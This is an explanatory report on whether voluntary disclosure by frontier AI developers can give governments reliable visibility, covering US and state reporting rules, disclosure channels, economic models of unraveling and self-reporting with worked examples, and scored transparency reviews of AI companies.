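# Whether voluntary disclosure by AI companies can give governments reliable visibility

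## What governments need to know about AI development and how companies tell them

Voluntary disclosure is information that an AI company gives a government or the public without a legal duty to do so. Compelled reporting is information that a company must give under a law, rule or order that carries a penalty. The difference matters most for frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

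The US federal government relies almost entirely on voluntary disclosure. *United States*, a November 2026 overview by the lawyer Tam, lists several bills in Congress that would require audits and incident reports, but none has become law. Among the states, California already requires some reporting, New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

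All these arrangements are meant to give governments visibility, which is knowledge of what AI systems exist, what they can do, how companies and customers use them, and what has gone wrong.

### What a government would need to see

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report and to whom. The list covers current and upcoming training runs, including the model's design, computing power, data and objective. It also includes the results of safety evaluations, evidence of dangerous capabilities (help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, deception), safeguards against misuse, the company's security standards, and incidents, including near misses. The paper proposes giving the development details only to governments, because they are commercially sensitive, and sharing the information on risks and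 safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well.

The US government once required a good part of this. Under Executive Order 14110, whose text is in the Federal Register (2023), developers had to report four things:

- training under way or planned;
- who held a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and how the holder protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model;
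- the location and power of large computing clusters.

Until officials set other thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at the hardware threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum and take longer, but this potential speed explains why the order covered planned runs and hardware as well as finished models.

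Early notice of a model's capabilities lets officials respond to them. If a company reports that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, Kolt and colleagues suggest, national security experts can propose further tests or other measures. Without such reports, *The Closing Window* (2026) warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The same paper concedes that capability reports are hard to interpret, because benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models, often miss important abilities, and nobody has a good method for turning a score into a level of risk.

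Security affects everything else in the inventory, because safeguards that work for paying customers do little against a thief who has copied a model's weights. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University considers the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state, which could quickly adapt them to its own purposes.

Governments can easily overlook internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use only within the organization that developed it. Staff may use a model internally for months before its release, or the company may never release it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than customer versions and wider permissions, including the ability to change code and launch training runs. A government that monitored only released products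 would see such a model late, if at all, and in its most restricted form.

### Why companies hold most of this information

The US government helped fund and develop many earlier technologies, so it had direct knowledge of them. CSET observes that frontier AI was developed by private companies and is comparatively opaque to the government. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers sometimes lack this information.

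Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct what a company knows about its AI system. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of this imbalance, including the model, the data, the internal documentation, the logs of actual use and the technical infrastructure. Training a copy of the model or gathering the data again would cost far too much. The internal documentation contains design decisions that nobody could infer from outside, so it is the most revealing material a company has and the most closely guarded.

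Outsiders can learn about a product once it is on the market, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so information comes out only when the company decides to release it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors from the US regulator work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. An AI regulator without such powers faces a circular problem, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

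Companies also have ordinary reasons to withhold information. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), several firms that sell AI to public bodies worried that anything they gave an agency would reach competitors through public-records laws. "Everything's FOIAed", one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Smaller firms without large legal departments felt this most, so the finding may not fully apply to frontier developers. Still, it suggests that disclosure depends partly on how governments handle what they receive. Kolt and colleagues would send sensitive reports only to bodies that can keep them secure and have the technical skill to understand them, and they expect governments to need considerable time to develop both capabilities.

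### Four channels of voluntary disclosure

Public documents are the most familiar channel. A system card describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Any government can read these documents, even if it has no other contact with the company. Rivals and criminals can read them too, which gives the company a fair reason to leave things out.

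Companies can tell governments things in private notifications and briefings that they cannot put in a public document. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer says it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The evaluation scored this commitment at 50% because "aim to" and "may" are so noncommittal. The company also judges whether the risk is material, and the public would not ordinarily learn whether officials received the information.

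Model access lets officials run their own tests. In pre-release testing, a government body or other outsider evaluates a model before customers can use it. The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Other agencies take part where they have special knowledge. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET.

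The last method is invited review, in which a company permits an outside investigation and agrees to its scope. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month to monitor model safety. How much a government learns depends on the review's terms. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes options ranging from a short public summary to detailed findings for officials alone, and leaves the choice to the company.

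### Five tests of a disclosure

A government deciding how far to rely on a disclosure can ask five questions about it.

- Completeness: is anything left out?
- Accuracy: is it true?
- Timeliness: does it come soon enough to act on?
- Continuity: will it keep coming?
- Checkability: can someone else confirm it?

It is hard to judge from published material whether a company's disclosures are complete. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies using only what they had made public, and acknowledged that a company might have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it. An official reading the same documents cannot tell whether a company skipped the work or did it without writing it up.

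*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) compared four voluntary codes, including the 2023 White House commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. All four call for companies to share information on dangerous capabilities, but none calls for them to do so before deployment. Information reported under the Hiroshima code is also hard to check. *Unmitigated?* (2026) describes the code's reporting framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

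Compelled reporting can also lapse if it rests on an executive order, because a president can revoke the order. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) records that the reporting duties under Executive Order 14110 ended when the order was reversed in January 2025.

A disclosure can pass some of these tests and fail others, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. From February, its engineers use a version without safeguards to write the training code for the next model. In August, the company releases the model with a long system card. Every figure in the card is correct, and a government laboratory repeats some of the evaluations and gets the same results. The card is accurate and, for the repeated evaluations, checkable. It is not timely, because officials first hear of the model six months after it began to do consequential work.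 If the card describes only the version that customers can buy, it is also incomplete.

Suppose instead that an executive had called an official in February to say that the model seemed alarmingly good at finding software flaws and that testing had barely begun. The call would have been timely but incomplete, impossible to check and quite possibly wrong. Early information tends to be rough, so a government that insists on full and verified reports may have to accept receiving them late.

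### Two opposing claims

Critics of voluntary disclosure argue that companies will choose what to disclose, and when, in their own favour, and may stop disclosing when the information matters most. Companies can do both without lying. CSET notes that they may resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and may hesitate to report harm for fear of damaging their reputation. Advanced capabilities and harm are among the things a government most needs to hear about early.

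*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models. This judgement carries some weight because the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper states that they did not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, was blunter about a non-binding international declaration in November 2026. He told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

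Defenders of cooperation reply that a legal duty to report will produce minimal compliance, in which a company sends little more than the law lists, with as little useful detail as it can. Legislators must write that list in advance, though the technology changes within months, and a company that faces penalties has good reason to have lawyers review each report before sending it. A safe harbour, a legal promise that the government will not use information reported in good faith to punish the company that reported it, may ease the fear of penalties without removing it.

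Companies that cooperate by agreement can give governments things that no statute specifies. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. California's law, as Kwon and Casper read it, requires companies to submit summaries of their risk assessments without the underlying evaluation data. In this comparison, cooperation gives governments more detailed information, but a count of the models that companies offered for testing does not show how many they did not offer.

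Defenders of voluntary disclosure can also cite unraveling, a prediction from economic theory that buyers or officials will read silence as bad news, so all but the worst firm will choose to disclose.

Many writers want a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. Anderljung and colleagues treat voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection as complementary, and they warn that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that companies, which have much of the expertise, should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

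The value of a reporting duty depends mainly on how it would affect the cooperation that already exists. If companies kept giving government testers access to unreleased models after a law required them to file summaries, the law would guarantee a minimum level of disclosure with little downside. But a government could end up knowing less than it does now, despite receiving more documents, if companies provided only the summaries.

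### The main arrangements, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023, voluntary: seven companies promise to share risk information with governments and report publicly on their models, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- October 2023, compelled: Executive Order 14110 requires reports on large training runs, red-team results and computing clusters; it falls in January 2025.
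- May 2024, voluntary: leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- August 2024, voluntary: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to US government testing, by the account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.
- August 2025, compelled: the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect.
- September 2025, compelled: California enacts SB 53, in force from January 2026.
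- December 2025, compelled: New York enacts the RAISE Act, in force from January 2027.
- May 2026, voluntary: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI.
- June 2026, voluntary: an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a framework of early government access to models.
- September 2026, voluntary: six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported.
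- November 2026, voluntary: governments and companies endorse a France-led declaration on sharing information about serious incidents.
- December 2026, voluntary: US officials and the Joint Commitment's signatories set target dates for auditors and internal controls.

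## What economic theory and laboratory experiments predict about voluntary disclosure

The unraveling argument goes back to separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They considered sellers who know how good their products are and buyers who do not. A seller with good news has a reason to reveal it, so buyers come to treat silence as bad news. The same reasoning applies to a company that knows how risky its AI model is and an official who does not. How far the argument holds depends on several assumptions, and later economists worked out what happens when some of them fail.

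### Unraveling with five firms

Suppose five firms make products with risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on an agreed scale. Each firm knows its own risk and wants officials to think it is low. A firm can disclose its figure or stay silent, but cannot disclose a false one. Officials know the five figures but not which firm has which.

If every firm is silent, the best guess about any of them is the average, 30. The firms at 10 and 20 look worse than they are, so they disclose. The average of the firms still silent then rises, which gives the next firm a reason to disclose.

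| Firms still silent | Officials' estimate of a silent firm | Firms that now disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 150 / 5 = 30 | 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 120 / 3 = 40 | 30 |
| 40, 50 | 90 / 2 = 45 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | none |

The firm at 50 gains nothing by disclosing its risk, and officials can infer that risk from its silence. They end up knowing all five risks, although no law required disclosure and each firm acted only in its own interest.

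This result requires that disclosure is free and truthful, that officials know every firm has the information and draw the right conclusion from silence, and that firms suffer when officials think badly of them. Real markets often fail to meet these conditions. The first theoretical issue in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin's 2010 survey of evidence from healthcare, education and finance, is why sellers do not all disclose voluntarily.

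### When disclosure is costly or ignorance is believable

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. If disclosing costs a firm the equivalent of 12 points of risk, the firm will disclose only when its risk plus 12 is lower than the officials' estimate of a silent firm's risk.

A firm discloses if its own risk score, plus 12 for the burden of disclosing, is below officials' estimate for silent firms. When that estimate is 30, the firm at 10 discloses because its total is 22, while the firm at 20 stays silent because its total is 32. The silent firms are then at 20, 30, 40 and 50. Their average is 35, so the firm at 20 now discloses too. The remaining three firms average 40. The firm at 30 would have a total of 42 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, as do the two riskier firms. Officials therefore can't tell the firm at 30 from the firm at 50.

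The outcome depends on what officials assume at the start. If they had initially suspected that only the firms at 40 and 50 would hide, they would have put a silent firm at 45. The firm at 30 would then have disclosed, because it would have preferred 42 to 45, and only the firms at 40 and 50 would have stayed silent, as officials suspected. More sceptical officials can therefore get more information out of the same firms.

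For an AI developer, the main cost of disclosure is probably what rivals and attackers would learn. Reporting confidentially to officials reduces that cost, which supports Kolt and colleagues' proposal to send development details only to governments. If confidentiality cut the cost from 12 points to 4, the firm at 30 would disclose, because disclosure would leave it at 34 and silence at 40. The firm at 40 would then disclose too (44 against 45), and only the firm at 50 would stay silent.

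Ronald Dye examined a different obstacle in 1985, which is that some firms have no information and cannot prove they lack it. Suppose five out of ten firms have never tested their products. Their risks average 30, but nobody knows the individual figures. The other five have tested and found risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.

The tested firms at 10 and 20 disclose as before. The remaining eight firms average (5 × 30 + 30 + 40 + 50) / 8 = 33.75, so the firm at 30 discloses too. The seven firms still silent average (5 × 30 + 40 + 50) / 7, or about 34.3. The tested firms at 40 and 50 look safer if they stay silent, so they do. This hurts the untested firms, because officials now put them at about 34 when their true average is 30.

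How well silence hides a poor result depends on how many firms might really be untested. If fewer than one firm in six were untested, the average of the silent group would fall below 40 and the firm at 40 would disclose. Frontier developers can hardly claim ignorance of dangers they have promised to test for in their own safety frameworks. But if no framework mentions a danger, an official can't tell whether a silent company found something or never looked.

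### How people interpret silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction with a two-player game. The sender has private information and can either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guesses what it is. The sender benefits from a favourable guess, and the receiver from an accurate one. If receivers assumed the worst about silence, senders would have no reason to withhold anything but the worst information.

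The senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback, so the senders who stayed silent were acting sensibly.

Even a moderate error by officials can stop unraveling early. Suppose that, in the five-firm example with free disclosure, officials move their guess only halfway from 30 towards the true average of the silent firms. When the firms at 30, 40 and 50 are silent, the true average is 40 and officials guess 35, so the firm at 30 discloses. When only the firms at 40 and 50 are silent, the true average is 45 but officials guess 37.5. The firm at 40 then prefers to stay silent, and officials underestimate the two riskiest firms by 7.5 points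 on average.

A VoxEU column on the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". With frontier AI, policymakers are themselves the receivers. Unlike players in a laboratory, they can employ specialists and ask a company why it left something out, but they get little feedback. If a system card leaves out a model's ability to attack computer networks, officials may learn what the company knew only after an incident, or never. An agency could get some feedback by recording each omission and comparing it with whatever comes out later.

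### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Dye's example fixed the number of tested firms. In practice, firms decide whether to test, and the best theoretical defence of voluntary disclosure is that a disclosure rule can affect that decision.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached a paradoxical result: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, a firm may as well test, because it can withhold a bad result. Buyers know this, so they do not believe a silent firm that claims ignorance, and unraveling follows. When disclosure is mandatory, silence means that the firm did not test. Buyers can then believe its claim of ignorance, so some firms will prefer not to test.

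In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell extended the argument to tests that cost money. In their model, each firm makes a different product and does not know its expected harm, h. The firm can learn h by paying for a test, the cost of which varies by firm. Buyers cannot see h or whether the firm tested. A firm with a result can reveal it credibly, for example through a reputable independent body.

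Let π(h) be the firm's profit when buyers know that the harm is h. Under a duty to disclose, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit with a known result minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. This is above zero because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm discloses only results better than the buyers' estimate for a silent firm, which Polinsky and Shavell write as E(h|N). That estimate must satisfy

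E(h|N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h|N)),

where q is the share of silent firms that really have no information. In the ten-firm example, five of the seven silent firms are untested, so the estimate is 5/7 × 30 + 2/7 × 45, or 34.3 again.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that a test is always worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure than under a duty to disclose, because a firm that tests can hide a bad result and a firm that does not test comes under suspicion. In the example of the ten firms, assume that each point of estimated risk lowers a firm's profit by one point. If a firm tests, officials estimate its risk at 10, 20 or 30 when it discloses one of those results, and at 34.3 when it hides a result of 40 or 50. The average estimate is 25.7, compared with 34.3 for a firm that does not test, so the test is worth about 8.6 points. Under a duty to disclose, the estimate is 30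 for an untested firm and averages 30 for a tested one. The test is then worth nothing, because the example leaves out the benefit of better pricing.

Now suppose that five of the firms can test for 5 points each and the other five for 20. The table shows how many firms would test and how many results officials would see. It also shows how these numbers change if testing gives the firm another benefit worth 6 points, such as finding faults before customers do.

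| Rule | Other benefit of testing | Firms that test | Results officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Duty to disclose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voluntary disclosure | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Duty to disclose | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Duty to test and disclose | any | 10 | 10 |

A duty to disclose can therefore leave officials with less information or more. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for social welfare.

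Their argument gives less support to voluntary AI disclosure than it first appears to. In their model, voluntary disclosure can be the better policy because more testing produces more good news, which helps people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. But voluntary disclosure never reveals the worst results. In the table, it shows officials the results of 10, 20 and 30, while a government worried about a catastrophe most needs to hear from the firms at 40 and 50. Extra testing could still help if a company privately fixed the dangers it found, but officials would have to trust that it had done so.

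AI developers also have strong commercial reasons to test what their models can do, since they need to know what they are selling. A duty to disclose would probably not reduce this kind of testing much. But a company that had to report every result might decide not to run expensive tests that serve only to find hazards, such as long trials of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

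#### Compulsory testing

In principle, requiring firms to test as well as disclose would remove the problem. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how firms gather information, it should require them to disclose what they find. But regulators do not know enough to do this well. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI testing law would have similar gaps, and new capabilities would keep creating more. The ten results in the last row of the table would cover only the hazards legislators had thought of.

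If firms choose the tests themselves, the results may contain little information. *Test Design* models sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose, and predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate. In the model, a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A developer's statement that its AI model stayed below a danger threshold resembles a pass/fail certificate. Even if the statement is accurate, officials may not learn from it whether the AI model was far below the threshold or just under it.

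#### Liability and hidden results

Polinsky and Shavell's results stay the same under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took too little care, because firms take enough care to avoid paying. But under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, so buyers have no reason to worry about the risk, and voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect. If buyers can also reduce the harm by being careful, the firm will want to reveal bad news so that they take precautions. This is some reason to combine disclosure rules with liability, but the reasoning depends on compensating buyers in full. In a serious AI incident, the victims may be bystanders, and the losses may exceed what the company could pay.

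Mandatory disclosure also requires the state to have some chance of discovering that a firm has a result. Polinsky and Shavell assume this and point out that governments have subpoenas and can compel testimony under oath. Without such a chance, a duty to disclose can make matters worse. Officials who trust firms to comply will take silence as proof that a firm did not test, and they will put the firm at 30 instead of the 34 they would have chosen under voluntary disclosure. The firm at 40 therefore gains more by hiding its result from these officials under an unenforced law than it would with no law.

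When a firm faces a real risk of being sued for hiding bad news, its silence can become reassuring. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled a firm that faces this risk and whose value changes over time. The risk crowded out disclosures of good news, but they found that stricter law could still be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information was proprietary. For AI, this implies that a well-enforced duty to report incidents might reduce favourable announcements while making the absence of a report more meaningful.

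### Self-reporting when officials can investigate

Unlike a risky product, an incident or a broken rule may lead the government to punish the firm. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when an offender will come forward. In the model, an authority investigates each party with probability p and imposes a penalty s if it finds an offence, so an offender who stays silent expects to pay p × s. If the authority charges a lower penalty, r, to anyone who reports, an offender will report when r is no more than p × s.

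For example, if a company that hides an offence has a 20% chance of being discovered and fined $50 million, it expects to lose $10 million. It will report the offence if the fine for companies that report is $10 million or less. Setting that fine at exactly $10 million deters the offence as much as offering no reduction, because the company expects to lose the same amount whether or not it reports. The authority saves the cost of investigating companies that report, and a company that dislikes risk benefits from facing a known fine instead of an uncertain one.

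Kaplow and Shavell prove that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour and has lower enforcement costs. In the best scheme, every offender reports. The analysis also covers accidents, as when a firm takes precautions against a chemical leak and reports any leak that still happens.

All of this depends on the chance of discovery. If it falls from 20% to 2%, a silent company expects to lose only $1 million, and it will not report if reporting costs more. Besides the fine, reporting can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers. If these other losses come to $3 million, the company will stay silent even under a safe harbour that removes the fine. Discovery is especially unlikely for incidents in internal deployment, which outsiders cannot see. Whistleblower protection and inspections may therefore encourage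 self-reporting more than a lighter fine would.

A safe harbour also weakens deterrence, because a company that can escape the whole penalty by reporting has less reason to prevent incidents. The effect is small when discovery was unlikely anyway, since the original penalty deterred little, and larger when officials would probably have found out. This suggests that officials should reduce penalties generously for incidents that outsiders could hardly detect, and more modestly for those that would soon have become public.

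Kaplow and Shavell caution that the advantages of self-reporting depend on the method of enforcement and can disappear. The enforcement savings they emphasise also matter less when a government has only a few companies to watch. In AI, self-reporting would mainly help officials learn of events they would otherwise miss. The model does not cover how soon they would learn of them, so an AI reporting rule would need a deadline as well as a reduced penalty for companies that report themselves.

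### Agreements made under the threat of a law

Companies may also cooperate to avoid legislation. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements between regulators and polluters in which firms take part because a law might otherwise be imposed. Such agreements can be cheaper than a law because they allow more flexibility.

The same logic applies to information. Suppose a bill would require a company to provide ten reports a year at a cost of $2 million each, and the bill has a 50% chance of passing. The company's expected cost is $10 million, and the government's expected number of reports is five. If reports cost only $1 million each under a flexible agreement, the company would be willing to provide up to ten to avoid the bill. The government would be better off with six or more. The number they agree on depends on who bargains better.

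If the chance of legislation falls to 10%, the company expects to pay only $2 million and will offer at most two reports. The agreement has the same form as before, but the government loses most of the information. A later paper is titled *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), and in this example the answer depends on the strength of the threat and on bargaining power. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches are most likely to work alongside a strong regulatory threat.

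A company that cooperates to prevent a law has less reason to continue once the law looks unlikely to pass. It may also offer a modest agreement while legislators are still undecided, to make the law seem unnecessary. The value of current voluntary arrangements in the United States may therefore depend partly on how seriously companies take the AI bills in Congress.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examined a further problem with threatening a whole industry with a law. If enough firms cooperate to prevent the law, the others can avoid it without cooperating. Suppose legislators will drop a bill as long as four of six AI developers share information. Once four have agreed, each has a reason to stay, because its departure would revive the bill. The other two can share nothing. This arrangement could be quite stable with so few companies, but the government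 would learn nothing about the two that stayed out, which might have the most to hide.

### Recent models of AI developers

Several papers from 2025 apply game theory to AI companies, though they address questions related to voluntary disclosure rather than disclosure itself. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models creators, who choose whether to pay extra to make their AI safe, and users, who choose whether to adopt it. Media organisations investigate the creators and tell users what they find. The paper examines how far such reporting could substitute for formal regulation while that regulation is still developing. The model resembles the product market in the original unraveling argument, except that an outsider supplies the information. It does not help much with internal deployment, where there are no users to refuse the product.

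*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a regulator, who either trusts developers to regulate themselves or requires verification before deployment. Commentators can investigate the developers or the regulator. The regulator's choice is central to government visibility, but developers in this game do not decide which findings to report.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for a company that makes a general-purpose model, a specialist company that adapts it, or both. Its main finding is that a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no rule. This result concerns safety standards and doesn't directly apply to reporting, but it shows that a weak rule can leave a government worse off when companies adjust to it. A disclosure rule can have the same effect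 when companies respond by testing less.

### Which assumptions fit a government facing a few developers

Some features of frontier AI favour unraveling. Officials know who the main developers are and deal with them repeatedly. They can put the same question to each and notice who does not answer. Companies also have less to lose by replying when the channel is confidential. US testing agreements spread from two developers in 2024 to five in 2026. This could be slow unraveling, in which staying out came to look bad, but fear of legislation would produce the same pattern.

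Another assumption, that silence is punished, fits government oversight poorly. Buyers in a product market automatically punish a silent seller by paying less. An official who suspects a silent company can't penalize it without some power over it, such as a government contract, an export licence or a credible threat of regulation. If nothing happens to the firm at 50, the firm at 40 has no reason to distinguish itself.

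The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, but with AI the same fact can please one audience and alarm another. A model that is very good at finding software flaws attracts customers and investors, but officials may restrict it. A company might therefore reveal a dangerous capability because it helps sales, or hide a harmless one because of how regulators might react. Officials can expect to learn more about dangers that are also selling points than about failures of control, which don't attract customers or investors.

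The assumption that firms disclose truthfully is also doubtful. Each firm in the example has a single risk figure that it can prove, whereas a developer has hundreds of test results, many open to interpretation, and can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which ones to publish. Independent testing brings reality closer to the model, provided the tester sees the version of the system that matters and chooses at least some of the tests.

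Most importantly, officials can draw conclusions from silence only if they know that a company has something to disclose. A missing test result for a released model can arouse suspicion because officials know the model exists, but they may not know about a model that a company has trained and used only internally, in which case they wouldn't notice that its results are missing. Governments could fill this gap by requiring companies by law to report only that a large model exists and when they began using it. Officials could then ask about the model's capabilities and draw conclusions from a refusal to answer.

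## Scored reviews of what AI companies publish

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to list what AI companies could disclose, which makes omissions easier to notice. They turn the list into questions, search company documents for answers and score each company. These reviews are the nearest thing to a systematic measurement of voluntary disclosure, but they measure completeness much more than accuracy.

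### Evidence for the promises made to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, covers all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September and Apple a year later. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

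Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta earned that point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some child abuse.

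The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Forum membership may not explain this gap, because the members also build the most capable models and have the most to disclose. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

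All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. This difference would be expected if commercial interest drives disclosure, because capabilities help to sell a product.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 at zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, which is the average if Palantir gets full marks, but the text lists Palantir among the zeros.) Some silence is sensible, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

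On the public evidence, only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they shared non-public information with a government. Both earned the point through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. All 16 belonged to the institute's consortium, a forum for sharing information, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to tell the government anything they had not published. By comparison, nine companies could show that they shared non-public information with other companies.

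That count predates the CAISI agreements of May 2026. Under the same standard, they would probably add Google and Microsoft, bringing the total to four of 16.

### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The commitments study took its method from a yearly review that Klyman and Bommasani also work on. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on 100 indicators covering how they built their main model, what it could do and how people used it. The researchers relied on what companies had already published and let each company contest its score. The average score was 37 out of 100, and the highest was 54.

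*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the indicators but asked the companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average score rose to 58. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that much of the improvement came from information companies had never published before. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A group of academics with no legal powers obtained this information by asking precise questions and publishing the scores, which suggests that companies leave some information unpublished because nobody has asked for it.

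The average fell back to about 41 in the third edition, published in December 2025, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, says the researchers added indicators and tightened the criteria for several others. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Leaving out only Midjourney and xAI would raise the average to about 45.5.

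Comparing each company with its own earlier score removes the effect of adding new companies, but not the effect of adding harder indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Every company faced the same new indicators, so such uneven losses are hard to explain by the indicators alone. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

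Companies also became less willing to take part. Every company in the 2024 edition supplied a report, but a year later the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had reported the year before. This was a clear failure of continuity, though it broke no rule.

All five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, the pressure on them is far too weak to produce unraveling, in which companies disclose fully because silence is taken as a bad sign.

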